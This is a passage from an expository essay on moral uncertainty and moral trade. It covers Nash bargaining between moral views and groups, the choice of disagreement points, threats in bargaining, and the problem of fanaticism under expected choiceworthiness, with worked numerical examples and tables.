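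Unequal shares limit the minority further. Suppose the wisdom group holds 10 per cent of resources and the bliss group holds 90. If each devotes 10 per cent of the total to mixed societies, the bliss group rises from 90 to 96 per cent of its best possible future, and the wisdom group from 10 to 16. The bliss group would not devote more than 40 per cent of the total, because beyond that it would do better without a deal. Even at that limit, the wisdom group reaches only 40 per cent of its best possible future, which is short of mostly great.

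Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids as good as this are common for linear views. If the most efficient way to produce value on each view is very specific, a compromise may be worth little on either view, and each group does about as well by keeping its own resources as by trading. The minority's outcome then depends mostly on how much it started with. The number of other people who hold linear views, including selfish ones, also becomes crucial.

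Similar groups can have less to trade than dissimilar ones. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing, but they worship different deities and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie or Bob could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other, perhaps by building temples that leave a forest intact. The gains from trade depend on whether the same resources can serve both aims. Dissimilar groups don't always have a good deal available either, as the ecologists and animal welfarists had to share the same habitats.

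### Goods that everyone values a little

The 2026 follow-up also describes a way for people with linear views to gain much more. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values. Everyone also values new civilisations of happy, flourishing people, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy. If each person acts alone, she fills her galaxy with simulations of herself, which is worth 1 to her. If they all create flourishing civilisations instead, there are a million such galaxies, each worth a thousandth to her, for a total of 1,000.

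The arithmetic is the same as for hybrid goods. When n people with equal shares all switch to a good that is worth a fraction h of their favourite, each gets n × h times the value they had before. The switch is therefore worthwhile if h exceeds 1/n, which is a half for two people and one in a million for a million people. Forethought calls such goods moral public goods, because everyone who values them benefits from them whether or not they contributed. It counts the agreement as a form of moral trade, though it fits Ord's definition loosely, since it depends on a moral value that the parties share.

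A thousandfold gain may still leave each person with only a thousandth of the value she would place on what she most wanted, a million galaxies full of her copies. The result is great on the correct moral view only if the good that everyone values a little is close to what that view recommends. Forethought accepts that people could agree on the wrong good, or even on something worthless.

Each person would also prefer to keep copying herself while the others switch. Forethought first hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this free-rider problem but found it surprisingly hard to escape, since people might even alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good. It suggests that governments could tax people to fund shared goods. The benefits also depend on people's preferences. If people always spend a fixed proportion of their resources on each kind of good, as some present behaviour suggests,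 making the shared good effectively cheaper would not lead them to spend more on it.

### Verdicts for different moral views

Whether trade leads to a mostly great future depends on which moral view is correct. If that view is bounded above, as satiable views are, there is a limit to how good the future could be, however many resources it uses. Unbounded views, of which linear views are the main example, have no such limit.

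Views also differ in how they combine good and bad things. Suppose a bounded view has a maximum of 100, and a future contains goods worth 1,000 and bads worth 50. If the view subtracts the bads before applying the maximum, the net total is 950, so the future still reaches 100. If it applies the maximum to the goods alone, they contribute at most 100 and the bads take away 50. A huge civilisation can then produce enough bad things to outweigh any number of good things.

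Moorhouse and MacAskill's main verdicts assume that groups use a small but meaningful fraction of all resources to carry out some threats to make the world worse by each other's values. The last column shows their verdicts if nobody carries out such threats.

| Type of correct view | Mostly great future, with some executed threats | Without executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded; goods and bads counted together; bads don't weigh much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
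| Bounded; counted together; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded; counted apart | Unlikely, and the future may be worthless or bad overall | Likely |
| Unbounded; bads don't weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Unlikely if the view is linear |
| Unbounded; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely if the view is linear |

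A note in Forethought's essay shows why the weight given to bads matters so much. Suppose executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources in the worst possible way. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, because that 1 per cent produces bads instead of goods. If bads weigh 100 times as much, they outweigh the good from the other 99 per cent, and the future is bad overall.

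These verdicts are judgements rather than the results of a model, and the table depends heavily on how common executed threats would be, which is unknown. The essay doesn't estimate this and acknowledges that it has not looked deeply into the subject. The favourable verdicts on bounded views also seem to assume that a modest share of resources is enough to get close to the limit on value. If the limit were so high that the whole accessible universe could barely approach it, a bounded view would behave much like a linear one in a trade.

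Other problems could prevent trade altogether. If a few people hold all the power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. A majority might also ban something that it doesn't value but that a minority values highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to how most rich countries criminalise MDMA and psychedelic drugs, even though a minority values them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society.

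For someone who doesn't know which row of the table applies, the essay recommends preventing threats, even at some sacrifice, and giving satiable views the small share that would nearly satisfy them. It notes that how much this share matters depends on how the person compares the best future on a bounded view, which is modest, with the best future on an unbounded view, which is vast. Trade between groups can't settle that comparison.

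### A reader's reply

Few people have published replies to the argument about trade. One reply appeared in 2026 in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion with Moorhouse. The essay compares reaching a mostly great future to sailing to a small, distant island. The reader agrees that the island is small, but points out that, on the essay's own analysis, partial agreement plus trade will probably miss it too, because of the obstacles and the danger of threats. The reader would rather improve the ship, which stands for society, so that it reliably moves towards better waters even if it never reaches the island.

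The objection has some force against aiming at a particular ideal future, where a near miss may be worth very little, but less against trade. Reliable contracts and protection from threats would also improve the ship, because they would help Victoria and Paul today as well as groups that might one day divide the galaxies.

In his replies to another participant, Moorhouse leaves more room for optimism. He thinks a person could coherently expect to secure a future she considers great through trade, if she and the other groups can each provide what the other values while giving up little of what they value themselves. The series gives reasons to doubt this, but he doesn't think the view is "totally doomed". He also warns against treating a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as empty, since it could still be far better than the present, and its joy and freedom would be just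 as real.

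## What happens if no agreement is reached

Groups accept a deal when it is better than having none, so the terms depend on what each group would have without one. Suppose two equally powerful groups with linear views have to divide a region of space. Each values the whole region at 1 and none of it at 0. If they can't agree, they will fight over it, and each has an even chance of winning. If fighting would lower each group's payoff by 0.1, each can expect 0.4 from a war, and the natural deal is an equal division. But if it would lower group A's payoff by 0.3 and group B's by only 0.1, A can expect 0.2 and B 0.4. The Nash formula then gives A 40 per cent of the region and B 60 per cent, although both groups have the same weight and value the region equally.

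The war would leave the two groups with 0.6 between them, so an agreement saves 0.4. Each group gets what the war is worth to it plus half of the saving. When two parties divide something that both value linearly, the general rule is:

party 1's share = d₁ + p₁ × (1 − d₁ − d₂)

d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point to parties 1 and 2, p₁ is party 1's weight, and the bracket is the total gain from agreeing. Party 1 gets everything if the result is above 1 and nothing if it is below 0. The rule holds because the Nash product is highest when the parties' gains are in the same ratio as their weights. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put it, a party that stands to gain little from agreement has a stronger bargaining position.

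### Candidates for one person

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates for the disagreement point, the outcome if moral theories fail to reach an agreement: the worst outcome according to each theory, a lottery weighted by credence in each theory, and a default set from outside the bargaining, such as doing nothing. Each has a rough counterpart in bargaining between groups.

The choice can make a large difference to how Jane divides her savings among a fertility programme, a contraception programme and bed nets. With the earlier numbers (10 and −10 for fertility, −10 and 10 for contraception, 3 and 3 for bed nets) and a credence of 0.9 in total utilitarianism, the Nash formula gives nothing to contraception in any row and divides her money as follows.

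| Disagreement point | Value on total utilitarianism, anti-natalism | Fertility | Bed nets | Counterpart between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome on each theory | −10, −10 | 71% | 29% | Destructive conflict |
| Lottery weighted by credence | 8, −8 | 83% | 17% | Lottery for control |
| Doing nothing | 0, 0 | 16% | 84% | Each group keeps what it holds |

(The earlier figure of 78 per cent for fertility came from the formula without exponents.)

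### The worst outcome for each party

Jane could never bring about the disagreement point in the first row, because no single act is the worst according to both theories. Giving all her money to contraception is the worst use of it according to total utilitarianism but the best according to anti-natalism. Two groups, however, can reach such a point together, because a war can ruin a region for both.

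The worst outcome also depends on which options are available. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do. He has four applications.

| Application | All creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
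| Local eradication of a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the migraine research, which is worse than cash transfers on both theories, but its presence among the applications can change what Abdullah does. Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories. Without the migraine application, the worst outcomes are worth 10 and 0, and the formula selects the disease project. With it, the worst outcomes are worth −50 and 0, and the formula selects cash transfers. The possibility of a terrible result for animals weakens the bargaining position of the theory on which animals count.

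Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should choose as if he had never received the fourth application. They suggest taking the worst outcomes only from the Pareto frontier, which excludes the migraine research. That works for one person, who can ignore an option she has no reason to take. Groups can't always do the same, because a destructive war that one side might start affects the terms of a deal, even though some available deal is better for everyone than the war.

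### A lottery for control

In Jane's case, the credence-weighted lottery that Greaves uses gives a 90 per cent chance that all the money goes to fertility and a 10 per cent chance that it all goes to contraception. For groups, the counterpart to this lottery is a contest in which each side has some chance of controlling everything, such as the race between Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists.

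A real contest usually uses up resources, so even two linear groups that want exactly the same region can gain from settling. A lottery between one person's moral theories uses up no resources, so Jane can improve on it only because of the bed nets.

The lottery is also hard to define if a theory has several equally good favourite options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set this problem aside, but it affects every satiable view. In the galaxies example, any share above one thousandth is equally good on view C, so the value of the lottery on the linear view L depends on what happens to the surplus when C's side wins.

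- If C's side would use everything anyway, the lottery is worth only 0.01 on L. The Nash solution gives C's uses their full thousandth and L's uses the rest.
- If C's side would leave the surplus to L's uses, the lottery is worth more than 0.999 on L. Any deal has to match that, so C's uses get only 99 per cent of the thousandth.

C therefore does slightly worse if its side would have been generous with the galaxies it doesn't need. When the bargaining is between groups, there is a fact about whether C's adherents would be generous, because they would do something with those galaxies. A lone decision-maker has to make an assumption about this instead.

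### Doing nothing, or keeping what one holds

If nothing is done when the theories fail to agree, each theory has a veto over any deal it ranks as worse than nothing, even though doing nothing seems a neutral starting point. In Jane's case, the fertility programme can get at most 3/13 of the money, or about 23 per cent, because anti-natalism ranks any larger share as worse than nothing. This limit applies even if her credence in anti-natalism is one in a million, but if that credence fell to zero, the programme would get all the money.

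Sometimes it isn't obvious what doing nothing means, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention starting from whatever is best on non-moral grounds. For Kira, choosing her dinner, that would be the pork pie, which she enjoys most. The Human Welfare view ranks every other dish lower, so it would veto any alternative, and Kira would have to eat the pie despite being 60 per cent sure that it is wrong.

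Between groups, the nearest equivalent is that each keeps what it holds. A veto is easier to defend here, since a group that owns a galaxy can reasonably refuse to give it up for nothing. But ownership lets a group refuse only deals about its own galaxies, while the veto in Jane's case covers all her money. The shares model from Kaczmarek and colleagues is a closer match to ownership between groups. For Jane, its proportional split is worth 8 on total utilitarianism and −8 on anti-natalism, the same as the lottery. If that split is the default, anti-natalism has no veto over the 90 per cent of the money outside its share.

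Without an agreement, two groups with opposing aims may each spend all their resources cancelling out the other's work, as Jane's representatives would if she had equal credence in the two theories. The outcome would then be no better for anyone than if both had done nothing, and both would gain a lot from an agreement.

### When a 1 per cent theory gets everything

An extreme disagreement point can outweigh almost any difference in credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a person who has a high credence p₁ in theory 1 and a low credence p₂ in theory 2. Option a₁ is better on theory 1, option a₂ is better on theory 2, and she can also hold a lottery between them. The Nash solution is a₂ for certain when:

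p₂ / p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first fraction compares how much worse a₂ is than a₁ on theory 1 with how much better a₂ is than no deal. It is tiny if no deal would be a disaster on theory 1. The second fraction compares how much better a₂ is than no deal on theory 2 with how much better a₂ is than a₁. It is close to 1 if no deal is about as good as a₁ on theory 2.

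Suppose that the credences are 0.99 and 0.01, that a₁ is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, and that a₂ is worth the reverse. Let the disagreement point be worth −1000 on theory 1 and −0.1 on theory 2. Then:

- the left side is 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0101
- the right side is (1 / 1000) × (1.1 / 1), or 0.0011

The condition holds, so the person should choose a₂, the best option on a theory that she is 99 per cent sure is false. Switching from a₂ to a₁ would raise the gain on theory 1 from 1,000 to 1,001, an increase of 0.1 per cent. It would cut the gain on theory 2 from 1.1 to 0.1, a fall of about 91 per cent. The exponent of 0.01 greatly reduces the effect of that fall, but the weighted product is still higher for a₂ (about 934) than for a₁ (about 913).

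The disagreement point could be the worst available outcome for each side, which is zero on both theories if these are the only two options. The condition then can't hold, because a₂ is no gain on theory 1, and the solution is the lottery with a 99 per cent chance of a₁. The rule for shares also covers the cases in between.

| Disagreement point (theory 1, theory 2) | Chance of a₁, the option that is best on theory 1 |
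|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 99% |
| −10, 0 | 89% |
| −50, 0 | 49% |
| −1000, −0.1 | 0% |
| −1000, −1000 | 100% |

In the last row, having no deal is equally disastrous on both theories, and the high-credence theory gets everything. A disaster helps theory 2 only if it is much worse on theory 1 than on theory 2. Theory 2 benefits in a similar way if the disagreement point is good on theory 2. If that point is worth 0 on theory 1 and 0.9 on theory 2, the chance of a₁ is only about 10 per cent.

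A modeller could arrive at the disagreement point in the fourth row by accident. Suppose the person has a third option, worth −1000 on theory 1 and −0.1 on theory 2. Nobody would choose it, but if the modeller sets the disagreement point at each theory's worst outcome among all the options, the point becomes (−1000, −0.1) and the theory with 1 per cent credence wins. Taking the worst outcomes only from the Pareto frontier prevents this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether their condition holds in the real cases where people worry about fanaticism, because that depends on how one identifies the disagreement point.

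### A fact about power or a modeller's choice

Between groups, the same numbers would mean that a minority could ruin the majority while losing little itself. If that is true, the majority may be wise to give the minority what it wants, however unfair the result. Someone who disputes this prediction can cite evidence about the two sides' weapons, alliances or willingness to fight. Forethought adds that the distribution of power and the consequences of no deal can change over time, so groups that expect their position to improve have a reason to delay.

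The person who is 99 per cent sure of theory 1 has nothing comparable to fear. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the result is unsurprising in bargaining terms, because theory 1 has a very weak position, but add that this does not make the result more acceptable to someone who finds it fanatical. The position is weak because of a choice the modeller makes, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no uniquely compelling way to make that choice.

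If the modeller chooses a disagreement point because it gives sensible verdicts, those verdicts are no longer independent evidence for the bargaining model. The same point may also not give sensible verdicts in every case. Starting from nothing sends most of Jane's money to bed nets, which some people will find attractive, but it also lets a theory she almost certainly rejects block most of what she would otherwise do.

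### Threats

Since the disagreement point affects the terms, a group can gain by making it worse for the other side. In the division of the region, suppose that war is worth 0.4 to each group. Group A then commits to a way of fighting that would lower the value of war by 0.4 for B and 0.1 for A. War is now worth 0.3 to A and nothing to B, and the Nash formula gives A 65 per cent of the region instead of 50. A benefits without fighting, as long as B believes the threat. With equal weights, a group gains from a threat if carrying it out would hurt the other group more than itself. A group with a weight of 0.01 has to threaten a loss more than 99 times its own.

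In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he doesn't value at all. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. Threats differ in this way from the trades between Victoria and Paul, which both of them welcome.

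Executed threats weigh heavily in Forethought's verdicts on trade, but it also worries about threats that succeed. People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. A legal system might prevent this, but Forethought doubts that all groups would agree to one that reliably did so, or that it would last. There is little public research on any of this, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

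Whether moral theories within one person can threaten each other depends on the model. In the Nash model they can't, because theories do nothing before the bargain and only the modeller can move the disagreement point. In models where theories have delegates with votes or representatives with money, those agents could in principle make threats. But if a person such as Jane carried out such a threat, she would be choosing an option that was worse than another of her options on every theory she finds plausible. Bob might pay Alice not to do something she would otherwise do, whereas Jane would be making concessions to prevent something that only she could do and that she has no reason to do.

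The designer of an internal bargain can therefore rule out threats by stipulation. One way is to fix what happens without a deal, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do by having each representative spend its share as its theory recommends. A representative who threatened to do something else would not change the disagreement point. Newberry and Ord, who use the same freedom to stipulate in their imaginary lottery, suggest that it could also stop delegates from misrepresenting their preferences. Nobody can stipulate how real groups behave, so a treaty against threats needs the consent of the groups that might make them and some way to punish those that break it.

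Even sincere behaviour can have some of the effect of a threat. If Jane's anti-natalist representative could spend its 10 per cent only on bed nets, the fertility programme would keep the other 90 per cent. Because it would spend the money on contraception instead, the formula reduces the fertility programme's share to 83 per cent.

The list of options can have a much larger effect. Suppose the person with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 also has an option worth −1000 on theory 1 and 1.01 on theory 2. It is slightly better than a₂ on theory 2, so it is on the Pareto frontier, and ignoring options outside the frontier doesn't remove it. The worst outcomes on the frontier are now −1000 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, so the formula selects a₂ for certain, even though theory 2 has only 1 per cent credence and nobody has made a threat.

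## How a theory with little credence can dominate

In the last example, a theory with 1 per cent credence determined the whole outcome because of where the bargaining started. Under MEC, a theory with far less credence can do the same without any bargaining if the stakes according to that theory are high enough, which is known as the problem of fanaticism.

### Insects

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with the example of Heiyau, who thinks that suffering matters equally whatever the species of the sufferer. She is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10^19 insects are alive at any one time, so if her credence that they can suffer is one in a million, the expected number of insects that can suffer is 10 trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people. Heiyau therefore spends almost all her time, money and energy on relieving insect suffering, although she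 is almost sure that the project is worthless.

The sizes of the two populations are only a rough guide, because her choice should depend on how many insects or people she can help with an hour or a pound. A credence of one in a million is more than enough to favour helping insects if the effort that helps one person would help a billion of them, but not if it would help only a thousand.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give two similar cases. One person devotes her life to glorifying God because of a very slight credence that doing so has enormous value. Another gives up holidays forever because of a slight credence that taking one is as bad as walking past a drowning child. But they think it can sometimes be right for a theory with low credence to prevail. Someone who is almost certain of consequentialism might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because she still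 has some credence in an absolute rule against killing. It is hard to say how small the credence must be, or how large the stakes, before such caution becomes fanatical.

### Large populations

Heiyau's case is invented, but something similar may happen with moral theories that many philosophers take seriously. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, ask what MEC recommends to someone who is unsure how to compare populations of different sizes. The Total View, which total utilitarians accept, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, while the Average View ranks them by the average. On person-affecting views, only certain people count, such as those who already exist.

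The simplest case is adding one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose everyone in a population has a wellbeing of 50 and the new person would have 25. On the Total View, adding her is an improvement of 25 whatever the size of the population. On the Average View, adding her lowers the outcome's value by 2.5 if there are nine other people, but by only 0.000025 if there are 999,999. A large enough population therefore makes the gain outweigh the loss, whatever the exchange rate between the two scales and however small the credence in the Total View. Some philosophers have the opposite intuition, that such additions are good when the population is small and bad when it is large.

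Extinction is a more practical case. Greaves and Ord imagine that the present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime wellbeing to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They assume that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion new people each century.

1. The future would contain 70 trillion lives, so reducing the risk saves 700 million lives on average.
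2. The sacrifice costs seven billion people 0.1 per cent of their wellbeing, which is worth seven million lives.
3. On the Total View, the sacrifice brings a net gain of 693 million lives. On a person-affecting view, it brings a loss of seven million.

The gain is 99 times the loss, so under MEC a person who divides her credence between these two views should favour the sacrifice if her credence in the Total View is more than about 1 per cent of her credence in the other.

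The figures for settling other planets are far more lopsided. Greaves and Ord assume 100,000 settlements, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. They also assume that people alive at the start lose a tenth of their quality of life for a century. The gain on the Total View is then 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view. Greaves and Ord say that the Total View would still prevail, for any remotely reasonable credences, with only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each. That is a little too strong, because the ratio would then be 49 by the same arithmetic, and someone with a credence of 0.01 in the Total View would not favour settlement. Greaves and Ord treat 0.01 as about the lowest reasonable credence.

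These results assume that both views put the same value on the wellbeing of a person who already exists. The Total View prevails much less easily on scales that give each theory an equal say.

The Total View prevails because the stakes on it grow with the population, while the stakes on its rivals level off or shrink. A rival could outweigh it at large populations only if the stakes on that rival also grew without limit. The stakes on Jane's anti-natalism would do so if every extra birth counted as a further wrong. Greaves and Ord discuss a less extreme family, critical-level views, on which adding a person improves the world only if her wellbeing is above some fixed level. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in the Total View and 0.1 in a view with a critical level of 10. Under MEC, this is equivalent to a credence of 0.5 in a view with a critical level of 2. If future lives would fall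 below that combined level, each additional life counts against expansion, and under MEC she should prefer a smaller population.

### The calculation for C and L

The galaxies example shows where MEC and bargaining differ. The numbers are invented, and the calculation does not come from any of the works discussed here.

The lone decision-maker still has a credence of 0.99 in the satiable view C and 0.01 in the linear view L. MEC needs a common scale, so let the full satisfaction of C, which takes one thousandth of all resources, be worth 1 and let all the resources together be worth K on L. If C's uses get a share s of the resources, up to one thousandth, the expected choiceworthiness is:

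0.99 × 1000 × s + 0.01 × K × (1 − s)

Raising s adds value at a rate of 990 and removes it at a rate of 0.01 × K, so C's uses should get their full thousandth if K is below 99,000 and nothing if K is above it. For the Nash solution, let the disagreement point be zero on both views.

| Value of all resources on L (K) | Share for C's uses under MEC | Share for C's uses under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
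| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 98,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 0 | 0.1% |

The last column is the same in every row because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of either view's scale. With a credence of 1 per cent in L, L's uses get 99.9 per cent of the resources, however high or low the stakes are on L.

Both rules therefore give nearly everything to L's uses, and they disagree only about C's thousandth. On C, losing the other 99.9 per cent doesn't matter, so the lone decision-maker can give it up without sacrificing anything she values under the view she thinks is almost certainly correct. But giving up the last thousandth would leave nothing for C's uses. So a theory with little credence can get most of the resources without overriding its rival's interests, and the complaint about fanaticism is much stronger when it does override them.

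The dispute over the last thousandth doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the universe. When K is 99,000, that thousandth is worth 99 on L and 1 on C, which exactly offsets credences of 0.01 and 0.99. If the Milky Way alone satisfied C, MEC would give it to L's uses only if it were worth more than 99 times as much on L as on C. A smaller credence in L raises the threshold, but a large enough K still exceeds it. If the credence in L is one in a million, MEC gives C's uses nothing once K exceeds about a billion.

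By her other moral views, Heiyau could put every hour and every pound to good use, so whatever she spends on insects is a loss. If her views are linear and the disagreement point is the same as in James's case, the Nash solution gives insects a penny out of a £10,000 budget at a credence of one in a million.

### When the surplus is not free

The 99.9 per cent result holds only if what happens to the surplus does not matter at all on C. It disappears if L's uses are bad on C. Suppose that on C, devoting all the resources to L's uses would be as bad as the full satisfaction of C is good. Once C's uses have their thousandth, the value of a division on C is 1 − (1 − s), or s, while its value on L is still proportional to 1 − s. Any gain on one view is then a loss on the other, and the Nash formula gives L's uses 1 per cent of the resources.

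L's share of the surplus can fall a great deal if C values the surplus even slightly. Suppose the first thousandth is still worth 1 on C, but giving all of the surplus to C's uses adds a small amount e, and giving them part of it adds proportionally less. The Nash solution then gives L's uses a share of 0.01 × (1 + 1/e), or the whole surplus if this exceeds 1.

| Value of the whole surplus on C (e) | Share of the surplus for L's uses |
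|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | 100% |
| 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2% |

If, on C, the surplus is worth a tenth as much as the first thousandth, L's uses get only 11 per cent of it. Under MEC they would get all of it if K is more than about 10. So the Nash solution protects a high-credence theory's minor interests as well as its main ones, and L's uses get a large share of the surplus only if C is almost perfectly satiable.

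The result also depends on starting from zero. In the shares model, C's representative starts with 99 per cent of the resources. Under Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule for indifferent representatives, it may hand over its surplus but has no reason to.

A lone decision-maker who is unsure between C and L has a reason to give up the surplus, though that reason comes from outside the bargain. Keeping the surplus is no better than giving it up according to C, and worse according to L. Jane faces the same kind of choice between the foie gras and the risotto. A group that holds 99 per cent of the galaxies and is certain of C lacks this reason. Its members would need another, such as a payment they value or a mild wish to see other people's hopes fulfilled.

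### Is fanaticism a mistake?

Most of the debate about fanaticism concerns uncertainty about facts. The usual example is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite benefit you name. If there is any chance that he is telling the truth, a large enough benefit gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) calls fanaticism "extremely counterintuitive" and argues for a more moderate view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less sure that fanaticism is a mistake, or that anyone can reasonably avoid it.

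Their doubt about avoiding it rests on the result by Nick Beckstead that Newberry and Ord use to excuse cycles in the moral parliament. The argument, which Beckstead has since developed with Teruji Thomas, can be put as a series of swaps that begins with the certainty of saving one life. Each swap cuts the chance of success by 1 per cent of its current level and makes the prize a million times larger. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 1,375 of them the chance of success is below one in a million. If each swap really was an improvement, this long shot is better than saving the life for certain, a conclusion Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. The timid alternative is to refuse one of the swaps, and therefore to hold that no prize, however large, can make up for a 1 per cent cut in the chance of winning. The only other way out is to deny that a series of improvements must end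 in something better.

Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends the view that a tiny chance of trillions of additional blissful lives can be better than saving one extra life for certain. Giving up total utilitarianism does not avoid the problem. The forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* points out that expected value theory also gives fanatical verdicts when combined with most rival views, including the Average View, because they too set no limit on how good an outcome can be.

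*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: that "better than" never runs in a circle, a minimal dominance principle (roughly, that an option sure to turn out better is better), and that any outcome can be made better or worse. Satiable views such as C deny the last principle, since on C nothing can improve an outcome once C has its thousandth. But Tarsney's argument for accepting even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious assumptions, so the paper makes a stronger case against rejecting fanaticism entirely than for accepting it.

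MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC against the charge of fanaticism by arguing that whatever solves the problem for uncertainty about facts will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this. One way to resist the mugger is to hold that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be for you, so that he can't promise enough. For moral uncertainty, every theory in which a person has some credence would need such a limit, and total utilitarianism has none. Baker cites the philosopher Bradley Monton's point that a calculation can always include one more orphan, whose wellbeing matters as much as that of the others. The running example supports Baker's doubt, since the lone decision-maker's credence of 0.01 in L exposes her to unlimited stakes even though C has a limit.

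Infinite stakes make matters worse, because any credence above zero in a theory on which an act is infinitely good outweighs every finite consideration. If the person also has some credence in a theory on which the same act is infinitely bad, the act's expected choiceworthiness is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this problem "simply breaks MEC" unless someone solves it.

Greaves and Ord take a position between these camps. They agree that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is good should not determine what anyone does, and they think expected value theory probably gives the wrong answer about the mugger. But people sensibly insure their homes even though the chance of a claim is well under 1 per cent, so any repair to the theory should affect only extreme cases. They think choices about extinction and settlement are more like home insurance than like those extreme cases,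 because everyone should have more than a tiny credence in the Total View and because its implications for these choices are not repugnant.

Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with another result. Under MEC, for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, vastly larger population whose members' lives are barely above the combined critical level. This holds however small the credence in the Total View and its relatives. They think this is much closer to the mugging, and they don't consider it unreasonable to reject MEC because of results like these.

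By their standard, a credence of 0.01 in L is not minute. So if giving up C's last thousandth is fanatical, that is because it sacrifices everything that matters according to C, which has a credence of 0.99. This is true whatever we should conclude from the mugger case about tiny chances.

### How far bargaining escapes

Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to fanaticism as a virtue of bargaining, though they accept that the wider debate is unsettled. In one of their examples, a donor is confident that she should buy bed nets, which will save a child's life. She has very little credence in a religion according to which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. If the religion is true, saving a soul is worth astronomically more than saving a life, so under MEC even her very small credence could redirect her donation. In the shares model, the religious charity gets only a fraction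 of the money equal to her credence in the religion. In the Nash model, a badly placed disagreement point can still let such a theory determine the outcome, as described in the last section.

This resistance has the drawback that Beckstead's argument predicts. When two linear views divide a budget in proportion to credence, no increase in the stakes according to one view can make up for even a slight fall in credence in that view. This is an extreme form of timidity about moral stakes. Someone who finds timidity as hard to accept as recklessness should not regard the Nash model as a solution.

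This resistance to fanaticism also applies only between theories. When the facts are uncertain, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model uses each theory's own expected values, so an unlikely factual possibility with high enough stakes can still dominate a theory's evaluation of the options. Heiyau's doubt about insect sentience is a good test because it isn't obvious whether the doubt is factual or moral. Suppose two versions of her can each use the same money to help either one person or a million insects.

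- The first is certain that all sentient creatures matter equally and thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that insects are sentient. With only one theory, the Nash model simply maximises expected value. Helping insects is a thousand times better in expectation, so she gives them all her money.
- The second knows all the relevant facts about insects, but has a credence of only 0.001 in a moral theory on which creatures like that matter. The Nash model gives insects 0.1 per cent of her money, if the disagreement point is again the worst outcome on each theory.

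Under MEC, both women should spend everything on insects. Under the Nash model, Heiyau has to work out whether her doubt is factual or moral before she can decide what to do with her money. MacAskill and colleagues found this same requirement bizarre in the case of the chickens.

### Stakes between groups

Greaves and Ord mention that groups whose members disagree could also use the expected-value approach. In a civilisation that did so, the 1 per cent who believe in L would become entitled to the majority's utopia as well, just by declaring that the galaxies were worth more than 99,000 times as much. Unlike a moral theory, a faction can misstate its stakes, and under this rule every faction would gain by exaggerating them. The other 99 per cent would have no reason to agree to the rule and would have enough power to reject it.

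A faction's belief in its own importance does not by itself affect a bargain. Newberry and Ord make a similar point about the moral parliament, where a theory's delegates can't gain influence overall by treating more decisions as high-stakes. Strong preferences affect a deal only through what people are willing to give up or able to do. L's adherents would give up a great deal for the majority's surplus, because they value it almost as much as owning everything.

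L's adherents may have trouble finding anything to offer in exchange. Forethought's coin collector could pay with money, but C's adherents already have far more resources than they can use, so more resources are worth nothing to them. L's adherents would have to offer something that C's adherents can't supply for themselves, such as their own part of the Milky Way, rare skills or a promise not to fight. Otherwise, L's adherents keep the 1 per cent they started with, plus whatever C's adherents choose to give away.

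## How a resource-hungry theory can be swamped

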